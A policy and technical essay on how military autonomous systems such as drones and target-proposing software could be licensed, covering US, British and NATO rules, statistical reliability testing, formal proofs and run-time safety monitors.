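Looser guidance applies to many of these systems. In 2021 the department set out six "Responsible AI" tenets, which encourage testing and real-time monitoring. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined how teams follow them. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey of ten officials on ten projects, including tools that identify targets, process surveillance and support tactical decisions. Six officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Four said their requirements were not aligned with the tenets,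 and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample, and some were at an early stage, but the uncertainty about monitoring matters because a licence depends on monitoring to show when it should end.

The tenets come from a memo, and Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, stressed that it does not have the standing of a department instruction. According to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), the office behind the tenets had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's responsible-AI plan were incomplete in April. The working council on the subject did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. It would be hard to build a licensing authority on an office this small.

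One binding instruction, in force since 8 September 2026, applies to code whether or not it belongs to a weapon. It treats code written by AI as unverified and requires a person to review and approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to safety or security. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that teams must also keep a record of the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software. An authority could use that record to check whether a drone runs the software it licensed, but not to learn how the drone flies in wind.

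### NSPM-11 and the overdue update

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which is much wider than the directive because it covers AI throughout the armed forces and intelligence agencies. All AI that these bodies adopt must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and they must carry out rigorous testing, evaluation, validation and verification.

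The memorandum defines reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions. It defines robustness as the ability to maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". A licence could restrict a drone to the conditions in which it is reliable, but the wind may rise above the permitted limit after take-off. An authority would therefore also want some evidence of how the drone performs just outside those conditions. The memorandum does not set a level of performance that a system must reach, or name an official who must refuse a system that falls short.

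Some of that detail may come later. The secretary and the director of national intelligence had 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security. The White House also wants a test range for such uses. But it ordered agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. It also rescinded the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum on the subject and the associated guidance, which had required risk assessments, realistic tests and monitoring for "high-impact" uses of AI. Officials had 90 days to issue a replacement policy.

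The secretary also had 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update Directive 3000.09, and must then review it every year. No announcement of a new version has turned up in press coverage up to early December. The 2023 text still applies unless the department revised the directive quietly, as NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports it did with its targeting doctrine in April.

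Two proposals for the update disagree about how far it should go. In *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argue that officials still look for autonomy in the drone or missile, even though it increasingly lies in the software that commands them. Such software can combine sensor feeds, assign targets and determine when to strike. Bondar and Mande would define an autonomous weapon system as any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is in a munition or is software that directs the force.

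This would close a gap. Battle-management software that could choose a target and launch a drone at it would need the senior review even if each drone, taken alone, only followed orders. But the definition would still exclude the software most relevant here, programs that propose targets to an officer, because they do not engage anything without human intervention. Bondar and Mande also write that any agent whose actions can lead to a kill would fall within the directive. That is much broader than their definition and could include the reconnaissance drone. The department would have to choose between the two, and the broader version would require three very busy officials to review far more systems.

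*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026), published in the law and policy journal Just Security, argues for keeping the definitions but making their limits clearer. The definitions had already come up in the February dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic. The article's main concern is the "specific target group" that an operator may select for a semi-autonomous weapon. It suggests that the directive leaves open how broad such a group can be. However, the directive does state that a general class of targets, or a particular model of tank, does not qualify.

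Just Security gives a more troubling example, in which aerial reconnaissance finds a formation of enemy tanks and a brigade launches a swarm of drones at it 20 minutes later. When the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. Should the drones hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation? The operator chose a formation that no longer exists, so the selection of targets now depends on the software. A licence for the weapon alone may be inadequate here, because whether the strike remains semi-autonomous depends partly on how old the reconnaissance is, and the reconnaissance drone needs no approval under the directive.

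The same article notes that AI agents that propose or carry out multi-step plans have no clear place in the current categories. The department could create a category for them, or it could leave the definition of a weapon unchanged and add a separate testing requirement for any software whose output officers use to direct force. Under the second option, software that produces target lists would need testing even though a list is not a weapon.

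### The counter-drone memo

The closest thing to licensing in current US practice is the approval of defences against drones, which include sensors, jammers and weapons. On 28 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo to speed up these approvals. The Pentagon was also preparing an Autonomous Warfare Command through Project Agincourt (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

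Several of the memo's terms would suit a licence. When testing points to low or manageable risk, officials are to issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals, which let operators use the system while others finish the longer paperwork. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a rule of reciprocity. If another service or federal agency has already cleared a component, configuration, use or test result, officials must use its documents to speed up approval for a commander who faces the same threat. The services may not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless "a material change creates a new risk", according to the official release reproduced in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*.

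Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* that a joint task force will keep technical data, common hazard assessments and approved safety measures in one place to make reuse possible. Tate and colleagues similarly recommended that programmes share test equipment and standards. The memo also sensibly counts delivery of a system as a success only if operators have the training, policies and permissions to use it lawfully and safely.

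How well this works will depend on what officials regard as a material change. Suppose a service has cleared a detector and jammer for a desert base with empty skies, and a base beside a town wants the same system, in the same configuration and for the same use. The town has hobby drones, and its phones and routers emit many radio signals, so the detector may raise many more false alarms. If officials treat the new surroundings as a material change, the safety review starts again and the memo works much like a licence with conditions. If they look only at the equipment, they will approve it for new places using old evidence that has little bearing on them.

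The memo also shifts the burden of explanation onto officials who refuse requests, who must sign an explanation and send it to the task force. If an official does nothing for 30 days, the requester must tell the secretary's office. Accounts of the memo mention no matching duty to explain why earlier results apply at a new site. Under evidence-based licensure, the applicant has to make the case, and a gap in the evidence narrows the permission.

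Some of this pressure is reasonable, because unauthorised drones have been flying over US bases, and a base that waits months for a jammer is at risk throughout. Tate and colleagues gave little attention to the risks of delay, and a licensing authority that ignored them would make bad decisions. The memo tells commanders to weigh these risks alongside the risk of using the system, which seems right. But urgency can only justify accepting more risk, not make the detector more accurate, so an approval should state whether it is based on urgency or on the detector's accuracy.

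Under the memo, legal reviews of counter-drone weapons should take no more than ten days once reviewers have the information they need. Systems that are not weapons, such as passive sensors, will not face extensive review, even though a passive sensor's output may lead an operator to mistake a light aircraft for a hostile drone.

Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the counter-drone guidance, dated 5 November. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it removed references to a deputy general counsel for unmanned programmes and a line about that lawyer helping to coordinate a fielding review. Completed legal reviews now go to the department's general counsel through the task force's own legal adviser. The Pentagon did not explain the change. The reported corrections change the route that legal papers take but not the rules on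 evidence. Officials must still record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction".

### Airworthiness and weapons safety

Older safety rules already cover parts of the problem, including some that Directive 3000.09 leaves out. US military aircraft, including unarmed drones, need an airworthiness approval from their own service. The Department of Defense defines airworthiness as the ability of a particular configuration of an air system to begin, sustain and end flight safely within its approved usage and limits. The approval has most of the structure of a licence, since it is granted to a specific configuration and sets conditions. The US Navy also issues interim flight clearances, so limited permission was ordinary in aviation long before the counter-drone memo.

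Airworthiness, however, concerns whether an aircraft can fly safely, not whether it accomplishes its mission. A drone that photographs the wrong ridge can still be airworthy. The rules also developed around aircraft whose behaviour engineers could specify in advance. For example, the 2009 edition of STANAG 4671, NATO's airworthiness standard for larger fixed-wing drones, excluded aircraft whose actions the crew cannot predict, which include many of the systems for which predictive dependability is hardest to establish.

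Weapons-safety engineers follow the US military standard MIL-STD-882E, which Directive 3000.09 cites. They list the hazards, rate the severity and probability of each, and ask an official of suitable rank to accept the remaining risk. Past data seldom give a usable probability that software will fail, so for software they assess how much control it has over the hazard instead. That degree of control and the severity of the possible accident determine how rigorously engineers must analyse and test the code.

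Software that controls dangerous hardware by itself gets the strictest treatment. Software that only supplies information for a person's decision can fall into a lower category called "influential", which requires less work even if the worst accident would be a catastrophe. The lower category assumes that the person provides a separate check. For a program that proposes targets, this holds only if the officer examines each proposal. An officer who has twenty seconds and usually presses "approve" adds little protection, and engineers who classed the program as influential would have tested it too lightly. They would need evidence about how officers behave before they could choose the right category.

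The safety standard also covers only accidents, meaning unintended death, injury, illness, and damage to property or the environment. If a supply vehicle stops at every pothole and leaves a gun battery without ammunition, that is not an accident under the standard, even though it may lose the battle. Someone else has to judge effectiveness, and the safety and effectiveness findings may never appear in the same document.

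### Britain and NATO

Britain applies one policy to all military AI, including decision aids and unarmed vehicles, with no separate threshold for weapons. The Ministry of Defence's directive on dependable AI (JSP 936) puts into practice five ethical principles that the ministry adopted in 2022, one of which requires AI systems to be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure. A senior officer in each major part of the ministry is responsible for ensuring that its AI projects comply. The reconnaissance drone and the target-proposing software would therefore both have a named person answerable for them, which US policy does not guarantee.

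British practice also comes closer to the dependability case. The ministry's safety standard for military equipment, Defence Standard 00-56, requires a safety case, an assurance case that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. The claim applies only to that application and environment, so the argument must be re-examined if either changes. The standard is limited to safety, and the ministry would have to extend the method to effectiveness and security to cover everything that Tate and colleagues meant by dependability. Britain lacks a single decision, based on all the findings, about which missions a commander may use the system for.

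NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board first met in February 2023 and began developing a certification standard for responsible AI, to help companies and institutions check that their projects comply with international law and NATO's values. A shared certificate could spare allies from repeating each other's checks, as the counter-drone memo does within the United States. But it would mainly be evidence about how a team developed its system, so a Norwegian commander who borrowed a drone certified in Spain would still want to know whether it had been tested in snow.

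### Legal review and the Red Cross position

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, also requires states that have joined the protocol to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined, but its own directives require legal reviews of weapons. For autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, the review must cover modifications as well as new purchases.

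Each state reviews its own weapons by its own procedure, few publish the results, and no outside body can refuse approval. The review also depends on technical evidence in a way that reviews of simpler weapons did not. A lawyer reviewing a rifle can assume that the soldier will tell a combatant from a civilian. If the weapon selects its own targets, the lawyer needs testers to establish whether it can make that distinction, and in which places. Tests on an empty range give the lawyer no good basis for approving the weapon's use in a town. A legal review completed in ten days must therefore rely almost entirely on evidence that others gathered earlier.

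Target-recognition software is also hard to classify. It is not obviously a weapon, but an armed force that bases its strikes on the software may have adopted a new means or method of warfare. A state that read the article narrowly could field the software without reviewing it under that article.

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, went further than review in May 2021, when it called on states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Such a ban would come close to requiring predictive dependability. For other autonomous weapons, it recommended limits on the types of target, on the duration, area and scale of use, and on the situations of use, for example by allowing them only where no civilians are present. It also wanted people to supervise the weapons and be able to switch them off.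 A licence could include these limits almost word for word.

The Red Cross would prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to attack people, rather than license them, however well they performed in tests. It objects both to the machine's errors and to letting a machine process determine who is killed.

States have discussed such rules since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where decisions require consensus. The Congressional Research Service counts about 30 countries that want a pre-emptive ban, which the United States does not support. In a 2018 paper, the United States argued that automated functions for identifying and engaging targets can make strikes more accurate and reduce civilian casualties. That may be true of some systems in some places, but a government relying on this argument needs to show how accurate its own system is in conditions like those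 of the strike.

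## What statistics can show before deployment

The most direct way to find out how well a system works is to try it many times and count the failures. Directive 3000.09 calls for "sufficient confidence" in a weapon without giving a figure, and statistics can supply one. A run of successful trials puts an upper limit on how often a system is likely to fail. Testers can run enough trials to support modest claims, such as that a reconnaissance drone completes at least 95 of every 100 flights. The number of trials needed rises steeply when the claim is stricter or covers more conditions.

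### From successful trials to a failure rate

Suppose a drone has the same chance, p, of failing on every flight, and the result of one flight does not affect the next. Its chance of success on one flight is 1 − p, so its chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A drone that fails on 5 per cent of flights has a 60 per cent chance of completing ten flights without a failure, so ten good flights are weak evidence that a drone's failure rate is below 5 per cent. The chance of completing 59 flights without a failure at that rate is just under 5 per cent. After 59 good flights, either the failure rate is below 5 per cent or the testers have seen a result that had less than a 5 per cent chance of happening.

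Statisticians call this 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 5 per cent. Testers who want confidence C need enough trials to bring (1 − p)ⁿ down to 1 − C. Solving for n gives the zero-failure rule:

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

About 3 divided by p trials without a failure are needed to show, at 95 per cent confidence, that the probability of failure per trial is below p. A similar calculation gives the number of trials needed if the plan allows one failure.

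| Failure rate to rule out | Trials with no failure | Trials with one failure allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Testers have to decide before they start whether to allow one failure. If they plan 299 flights with no failures allowed, but extend the test to 473 whenever they see one failure, a drone with a 1 per cent failure rate has about a 7.6 per cent chance of passing instead of 5 per cent. Planning to allow one failure takes more flights but rejects fewer good systems. A drone that fails on 1 per cent of flights passes the 59-flight test, which allows no failures, 55 per cent of the time, and the 93-flight test, which allows one, 76 per cent of the time.

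"95 per cent confidence" means that a drone with a failure rate at or above the limit would pass the test at most one time in twenty. It does not mean that a drone that passes has a 95 per cent chance of being good enough. If a company submitted only bad drones, every drone that passed would be bad. A commander would rather know how likely this particular drone is to fail. To calculate that, testers also need some idea of how good it was likely to be before they flew it.

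### Over a whole mission

Missions consist of many tasks, and small failure rates add up. Suppose a supply vehicle has to get past 50 junctions and obstacles, with a 99 per cent chance of handling each one correctly. If the outcomes are independent, its chance of a faultless trip is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60 per cent. A vehicle certified as 99 per cent reliable at each task could therefore make a mistake on about two trips in five. To have a 95 per cent chance of a faultless trip, it could fail at each task only about once in 1,000 attempts. Testers would need about 2,900 trials of each kind of task, all without failure, to demonstrate that rate.

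Testing whole trips takes far fewer trials, since 59 faultless trips support the 95 per cent figure directly. But that figure then applies only to trips like the ones tested. Testers can use results for single tasks to work out figures for new routes too, such as one with 30 tasks or one with 80.

The 60 per cent figure is too low if the failures share a cause. If fog causes nearly all of them, for example, they occur mostly on the few foggy trips, and more of the other trips have no failures.

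Risk accumulates faster when software makes decisions continuously. A target detector that examines ten images a second processes 36,000 in an hour. If it misjudges an average of one image in 100,000 and the errors are independent, it has about a 30 per cent chance of making at least one error in that hour.

### The price of breadth

A useful licence usually has to cover several conditions. Suppose five of them matter to the drone (wind, light, visibility, terrain and radio interference) and each has three levels, giving 3⁵, or 243, combinations. At 59 successful flights in each combination, the testers need 14,337 flights, which would take nearly four years at ten a day. Those flights would only rule out a failure rate of 5 per cent or more in each combination. A sixth condition with three levels would triple the number of flights.

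If the authority limited the licence to light wind, daylight and clear air, only terrain and interference would vary, and 531 flights would cover their nine combinations. This is the statistical case for starting with a narrow licence and widening it later.

Testing each combination separately also produces some false passes. If the authority licensed every combination in which the drone completed 59 out of 59 test flights, a drone that failed on 5 per cent of flights everywhere would still pass in about 12 of the 243 combinations by luck.

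Testers can avoid most of the flights by drawing the conditions for each one at random, in the proportions they expect in service, and counting all the flights together. Fifty-nine flights without a failure would then support a claim that the average failure rate across the mix is no more than 5 per cent. But an average can hide failures concentrated in a few combinations of conditions. If the combinations are equally common and the drone always fails in ten of them, its average failure rate is about 4 per cent. The claim on the licence would still be true, even though a commander would lose the drone on every flight in those ten combinations.

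As a compromise, testers could arrange 177 flights so that each level of each condition occurs in 59 of them. This would reveal a general weakness in strong wind, for example. But any particular pair of conditions, such as strong wind over a village, would occur only about 20 times, and a drone that failed on 5 per cent of such flights would pass all 20 more than a third of the time. Most of the full five-way combinations would occur once or not at all. The plan therefore relies on conditions not interacting much, which is not the case for a drone that is safe in strong wind and safe over villages but unsafe when the two are combined.

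### Why testing cannot reach very low failure rates

The case against relying on tests alone comes from the engineering of civilian aircraft and cars, where the failures that matter are extremely rare. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, considers software that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A single copy on test would run for more than a million years, on average, before its first failure. With ten thousand copies tested together, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

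Butler and Finelli used data from six experimental programs to examine whether engineers could save time by fixing each fault they found and projecting the improvement forward. For one program, the trend implied that engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Butler and Finelli found an exception for software that receives an input only once a day and that testers can run in a tenth of a second. About 16 months of testing could show that such software meets the same target. This could help with software that proposes targets from stored images, because a computer can process the images far faster than military forces collect them in a war. To show an error rate below 1 in 100,000, testers would need to run about 300,000 images without an error. But somebody must also know the right answer for each image, and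 Butler and Finelli warn that checking answers often takes much longer than producing them.

According to Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for some period without failing can give it only an even chance of running for the same period again without failing. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the observer can give the program an even chance of surviving the next 1,000, but has learned little about the next million.

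Their figures for a military-style command and control system show diminishing returns from testing. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the estimated average time to the next failure grew by a factor of 3.6, while the total testing time grew by a factor of nearly 12. Testers tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures first. The remaining faults cause failures less often, so they take longer to find and removing them helps less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

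In *Driving to Safety* (RAND Corporation, 2016), Kalra and Paddock applied the zero-failure rule to self-driving cars. American drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night. To estimate the death rate to within 20 per cent, the same 100 cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years.

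Crashes and injuries are far more common, so by the same report's estimate a few million miles without one would be enough. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* accepted the figure of 8.8 billion miles but asked why anyone would use only 100 cars. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour on 250 days a year, would cover that distance in 14 years. Such a fleet could provide evidence from ordinary use, but an official must decide whether to allow the cars on the road before that evidence exists. Kalra and Paddock propose regulation that changes as evidence comes in.

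How much of this applies to a military licence depends on the claim. Littlewood and Strigini observe that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because sophisticated equipment also protects its users from the enemy. A brigade may accept a drone that fails on one flight in a hundred, and most programmes can manage the 299 test flights needed to support that claim. It should not accept software that marks one ambulance in a hundred as a target, and if the acceptable rate is closer to one in a million, testing alone will hardly demonstrate it. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508, an international civil safety standard, highly recommends statistical testing for its most critical software but acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

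### Adding what assessors already know

The zero-failure rule uses only the trial results, but an authority usually also has evidence from design records, laboratory tests and experience with similar systems. Bayesian inference combines this evidence with the trial results. Before the trials, assessors state how likely they think various failure rates are, which is called a prior. They then use the results to update it. A prior can be so optimistic that it determines the conclusion before the first flight.

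Conservative Bayesian inference reduces this danger. Assessors state only the beliefs they can defend, and the method uses the prior least favourable to the system among those that fit these beliefs. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) applies it to the RAND problem. If assessors are 90 per cent confident before road testing that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers, they need 69 million miles without a death instead of 275 million. If they are only 10 per cent confident, they need 476 million.

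Their formula also works for less extreme claims. Suppose assessors want 95 per cent confidence that the drone fails on fewer than 0.1 per cent of flights. Its developers aimed for a failure rate of 0.01 per cent, and the assessors are 90 per cent confident that they succeeded. In the worst case consistent with this, the drone fails on exactly 0.01 per cent of flights if the developers succeeded, and on just over 0.1 per cent if they did not.

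The odds in the drone's favour start at 90 to 10, or 9 to 1. For 95 per cent confidence they must reach 19 to 1, which is 2.11 times as high. The probability of a good flight is 0.9999 with the better drone and 0.999 with the worse one, so each good flight multiplies the odds by about 1.0009. It takes 830 good flights to reach 19 to 1.

| Confidence before the trials that the drone meets 0.01% | Good flights needed |
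|---|---|
| 90% | 830 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 10% | 5,710 |
| Prior evidence ignored (zero-failure rule) | 2,995 |

The prior saves flights only if the assessors start more than about 56 per cent confident. If they start at 95 per cent, they need no flights. An authority that accepts this method should therefore examine the assessors' reasons for starting at 90 per cent as carefully as the flight logs. Zhao and colleagues suggest that good reasons could come from a simple safety subsystem, separate from the machine-learning software, that engineers can check by conventional means. They regard justifying strong enough priors for self-driving cars as an unsolved problem.

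More recent work has mostly shown that cautious assumptions greatly increase the evidence required. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) calculates how many tasks a system must handle before an assessor can give it a 99 per cent chance of completing its next 46 without failure. An assessor who starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely needs 4,602 successes. If the assessor specifies only the probabilities that this assumption gives to three broad ranges of failure rate, the worst case requires 46,861. One failure raises the totals to 9,229 and 52,320. Salako and Muhammad concede that, for ultra-high reliability, conservative methods still need prior beliefs strong enough to dominate the result.

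*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) uses the conservative method to calculate how much evidence from one environment counts in another. In its example, a self-driving car has operated in a city in winter, and assessors want to claim that it will fail in fewer than 1 in 1,000 traffic scenarios in summer. They are 90 per cent confident that summer is no worse, partly because difficult scenarios make up 9 per cent of driving in summer and 14 per cent in winter. A thousand failure-free winter scenarios then replace only about 120 summer ones. Further winter driving adds less and less because it cannot remove the doubt about whether summer is worse. The assessors could not use summer results to support a claim about winter, since they believe winter is harder.

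This is a more honest way to reuse evidence than accepting all of it or none, which seem to be the only options in the counter-drone memo. It would suit a drone that moves from mountains to flat farmland, but it would not help one that moves from a quiet border to a war, because nobody could defend the belief that the war is no worse than the border.

The level of detail in failure records also matters. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines a monitor that either allows a car's planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor can fail by missing a danger or by raising a false alarm, but some logs record only that it failed. The paper finds that assessors who use such logs can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions, even with a conservative method. In one scenario, after a single failure, an assessor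 who distinguished the two kinds of failure needed about a thousand times as many further successes to regain the lost confidence as one who did not. Testers of target-recognition software should therefore record whether it missed a rocket launcher or mistook a tractor for one, not just that it made an error.

### When the numbers stop applying

All of these calculations apply only to the conditions in which the trials took place. Suppose a drone fails on 0.2 per cent of flights in light wind and 20 per cent in strong wind. If 2 per cent of the test flights are in strong wind, testers will measure a failure rate of about 0.6 per cent. If the drone then goes to a coast where 40 per cent of flights are in strong wind, it will fail on about 8 per cent of them, although neither the drone nor the quality of the testing has changed. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software in general is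 reliable only in a particular environment, and that the test cases must match that environment statistically.

The trials must also be independent, and military trials often are not. Suppose a team completes 299 successful flights in ten days on one range. If each day's weather determined whether all of that day's flights succeeded, the team would have only ten independent results. Ten successes are enough to rule out a failure rate of 26 per cent, but not the 1 per cent that 299 independent successes would rule out. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) examines a model in which one failure makes another more likely. In the extreme case, where failures cluster completely, any number of successes in a row provides no more evidence than one. The paper concludes that assuming independence can make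 an assessment "extremely optimistic".

Salako and Muhammad (2026) found that if assessors have any doubt about whether tests are independent, a growing run of successes first raises their worst-case confidence and eventually lowers it. This is because a very long run without failure can start to suggest that the conditions were easy throughout. Testers can guard against this by spreading flights over many days, places, crews and aircraft, which helps more than adding flights on the same afternoon.

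Software updates cause a different problem, because the earlier trials tested the old version. If a drone receives new software every week, testers would need about 43 successful flights a day to re-establish the 1 per cent limit before the next update. Most updates are probably harmless, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much damage a bad fix can do. Zhao and colleagues tested eight models that predict improvement from past failures, using data from 51 months of Waymo's road tests, in which human drivers had to take over 528 times. The better models put the typical distance to the next takeover at 7,000 to 8,000 miles. Such estimates are useful for planning tests, but they give no firm assurance about the newest version, because a harmful update would not show in the data until the next failure.

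After a failure, it is more cautious to keep the failure in the record and assume that the repair changed nothing than to restart the count from zero, as developers are tempted to do. Salako and Muhammad cite 1997 work by Littlewood and Wright for this finding. In the example with 46 future tasks, an assessor who takes the cautious approach and treats all failure rates as equally likely would need 9,229 trials in total. A developer who restarted the count after a failure on the hundredth trial would stop at 4,702.

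An enemy can make even well-designed trials a poor guide to a drone's failure rate by changing how often a condition occurs. Suppose the drone fails in only one of the 243 combinations of conditions, but always fails there: strong wind, at dusk, in smoke, over woodland and under heavy jamming. If all the combinations are equally common, its overall failure rate is 0.4 per cent, and 59 random flights have a 78 per cent chance of missing the problem. An enemy who discovered this weakness could wait for a windy dusk, lay smoke along the tree line and switch on a jammer. The drone would then fail every time, even though the 0.4 per cent figure was correct for the conditions in the trials.

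Testers can look for such combinations by trying to defeat the drone as an enemy would. They have to keep those flights out of the count, because flights designed to make the drone fail are not a random sample of its missions. If the drone fails on one of them, the authority can exclude those conditions from the licence until engineers have fixed the fault. A search that finds no failures is somewhat reassuring, but nobody can convert that result into a failure rate.

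## Mathematical proof and run-time monitoring

A mathematical proof about a drone's software holds for every flight that meets the proof's assumptions, including flights in situations that nobody has tested. Three hundred successful flights, by contrast, are evidence about similar flights. Engineers have to justify the proof's assumptions about sensors, weather and machinery by other means.

### What a proof covers

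Formal verification means proving that a program, or a mathematical model of it, has a stated property. Tate and colleagues describe two main techniques in their companion volume. In the first, theorem proving, engineers derive the property step by step, often using software to check each step. Early proofs had the form "if the input meets condition A, the output meets condition B", which suits a program that computes an answer and stops. Flight software keeps running and reacting, so engineers state its properties in temporal logic, a notation for claims about time.

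In model checking, a computer examines every state that a model of the program can reach, looking for one that breaks a given rule. Early model checkers could handle only small systems. Newer ones analyze large groups of states together, but software for autonomous systems is still hard for them to check, especially when it involves a lot of randomness.

Computer scientists call a claim about what must never happen a safety property, and a claim about what must eventually happen a liveness property. "The drone never leaves the permitted area" is a safety property, and if the drone breaks it, the flight log shows when. "The drone eventually photographs the bridge" is a liveness property, and a flight log can't disprove it, because the drone might have taken the photograph after the log ended. Commanders need photographs by a certain time, so adding a deadline makes the claim more useful. It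 also turns the claim into a safety property that testers can check, such as "The drone never flies for 40 minutes without photographing the bridge."

Claims about the deadline are much harder to prove than claims about the boundary, because meeting the deadline depends on the wind, the camera and the enemy. But a licence needs both kinds of claim.

### A drone that must stay inside a boundary

Suppose a drone patrols beside a straight border, and the written rule is "The drone shall not cross the border." Let d(t) be the drone's true distance from the border in metres at time t, with negative values on the far side. The formal statement is:

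always d(t) ≥ 0

Engineers now need a design that makes this true. They write a small program that brakes as hard as possible when the measured distance falls to D metres, and then flies the drone straight back from the border. To choose D, they need four numbers:

- e, the largest error in the measured distance: 5 metres;
- V, the highest speed towards the border: 20 metres per second;
- τ, the longest delay before braking starts: 0.5 seconds;
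- b, the weakest braking: 4 metres per second, every second.

The drone travels at most Vτ during the delay and V²/(2b) while it brakes, so:

D = e + Vτ + V²/(2b) = 5 + 10 + 50 = 65 metres

The proof has two cases. While the measured distance is more than 65 metres, the true distance is more than 60, so the drone is inside. When the measured distance falls to 65 metres, the true distance is still at least 60. The drone then covers at most 10 metres before braking starts and 50 metres while braking, so it stops at or before the border and flies back. In both cases d stays at or above zero. The proof holds whatever the route planner does, even if it is a neural network that nobody understands.

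It does depend on everything in this table:

| Assumption | What could make it false |
|---|---|
| The position error is at most 5 metres | Jamming or false satellite signals |
| The drone never exceeds 20 metres per second over the ground | A strong tailwind |
| Braking starts within half a second | An overloaded computer |
| The drone can brake at the stated rate | A heavier camera |
| The drone starts more than 65 metres inside | A launch crew working too near the border |
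| The drone can fly back after it stops | A flat battery, or wind faster than the drone |
| The stored border matches the real one | Old coordinates |
| The computer runs the program as written | A hardware fault |

If a tailwind raises the top speed to 25 metres per second, the drone can overrun the border by about 31 metres, even though the algebra is correct. If an enemy sends false satellite signals that place the drone 200 metres further inside the border than it is, the program will not start braking until the drone is 135 metres past it.

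Tate and colleagues point out that such preconditions work well as restrictions on a licence. An authority could forbid flights in a tailwind above a stated speed, and a commander could check the forecast. A condition such as "no false satellite signals" is much less useful, because the commander may have no way of knowing whether it holds. Satellite positioning also has no strict maximum error, so engineers may only be able to prove that the drone stays inside with very high probability.

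A fixed margin of 65 metres is cautious, but it puts a strip of the permitted area out of reach. If the margin depended on the drone's current speed, a drone flying at 2 metres per second could approach to within about 7 metres of the boundary, but the proof would then need further assumptions about speed readings and acceleration.

### How a run-time monitor works

The braking program is a simple run-time monitor with a safe backup. Engineers call the general pattern the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001. It works like this:

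1. The main controller, which nobody has proved safe, proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts where the drone could be by the next check if it obeyed.
3. If the backup could still keep the drone within its limits from there, the monitor lets the command through.
4. If not, the monitor blocks the command and the backup takes over.
5. In some designs, the main controller gets control back once the drone is well inside its limits.

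The monitor has to act while the backup can still work. In the border example, it must act at least 60 metres before the drone reaches the border.

Engineers then have to verify only the monitor, the switch and the backup, which can be far simpler than the main controller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the backup can do less than the main controller. It may only be able to brake and turn round. But a mistake in the monitor or the switch would remove the protection, so Tate and colleagues insist that engineers verify these parts too.

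Recent research applies the pattern to controllers that learn. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026), a survey, describes the Neural Simplex Architecture, in which a neural network controls the aircraft until a decision module can no longer guarantee safety and switches to a verified controller. It also describes a group version, in which each machine runs its own monitor and the local guarantees combine to establish the safety of the group. This could stop drones from hitting each other, but it would not stop twenty supply vehicles from blocking the same narrow bridge unless someone had written a rule to cover that case.

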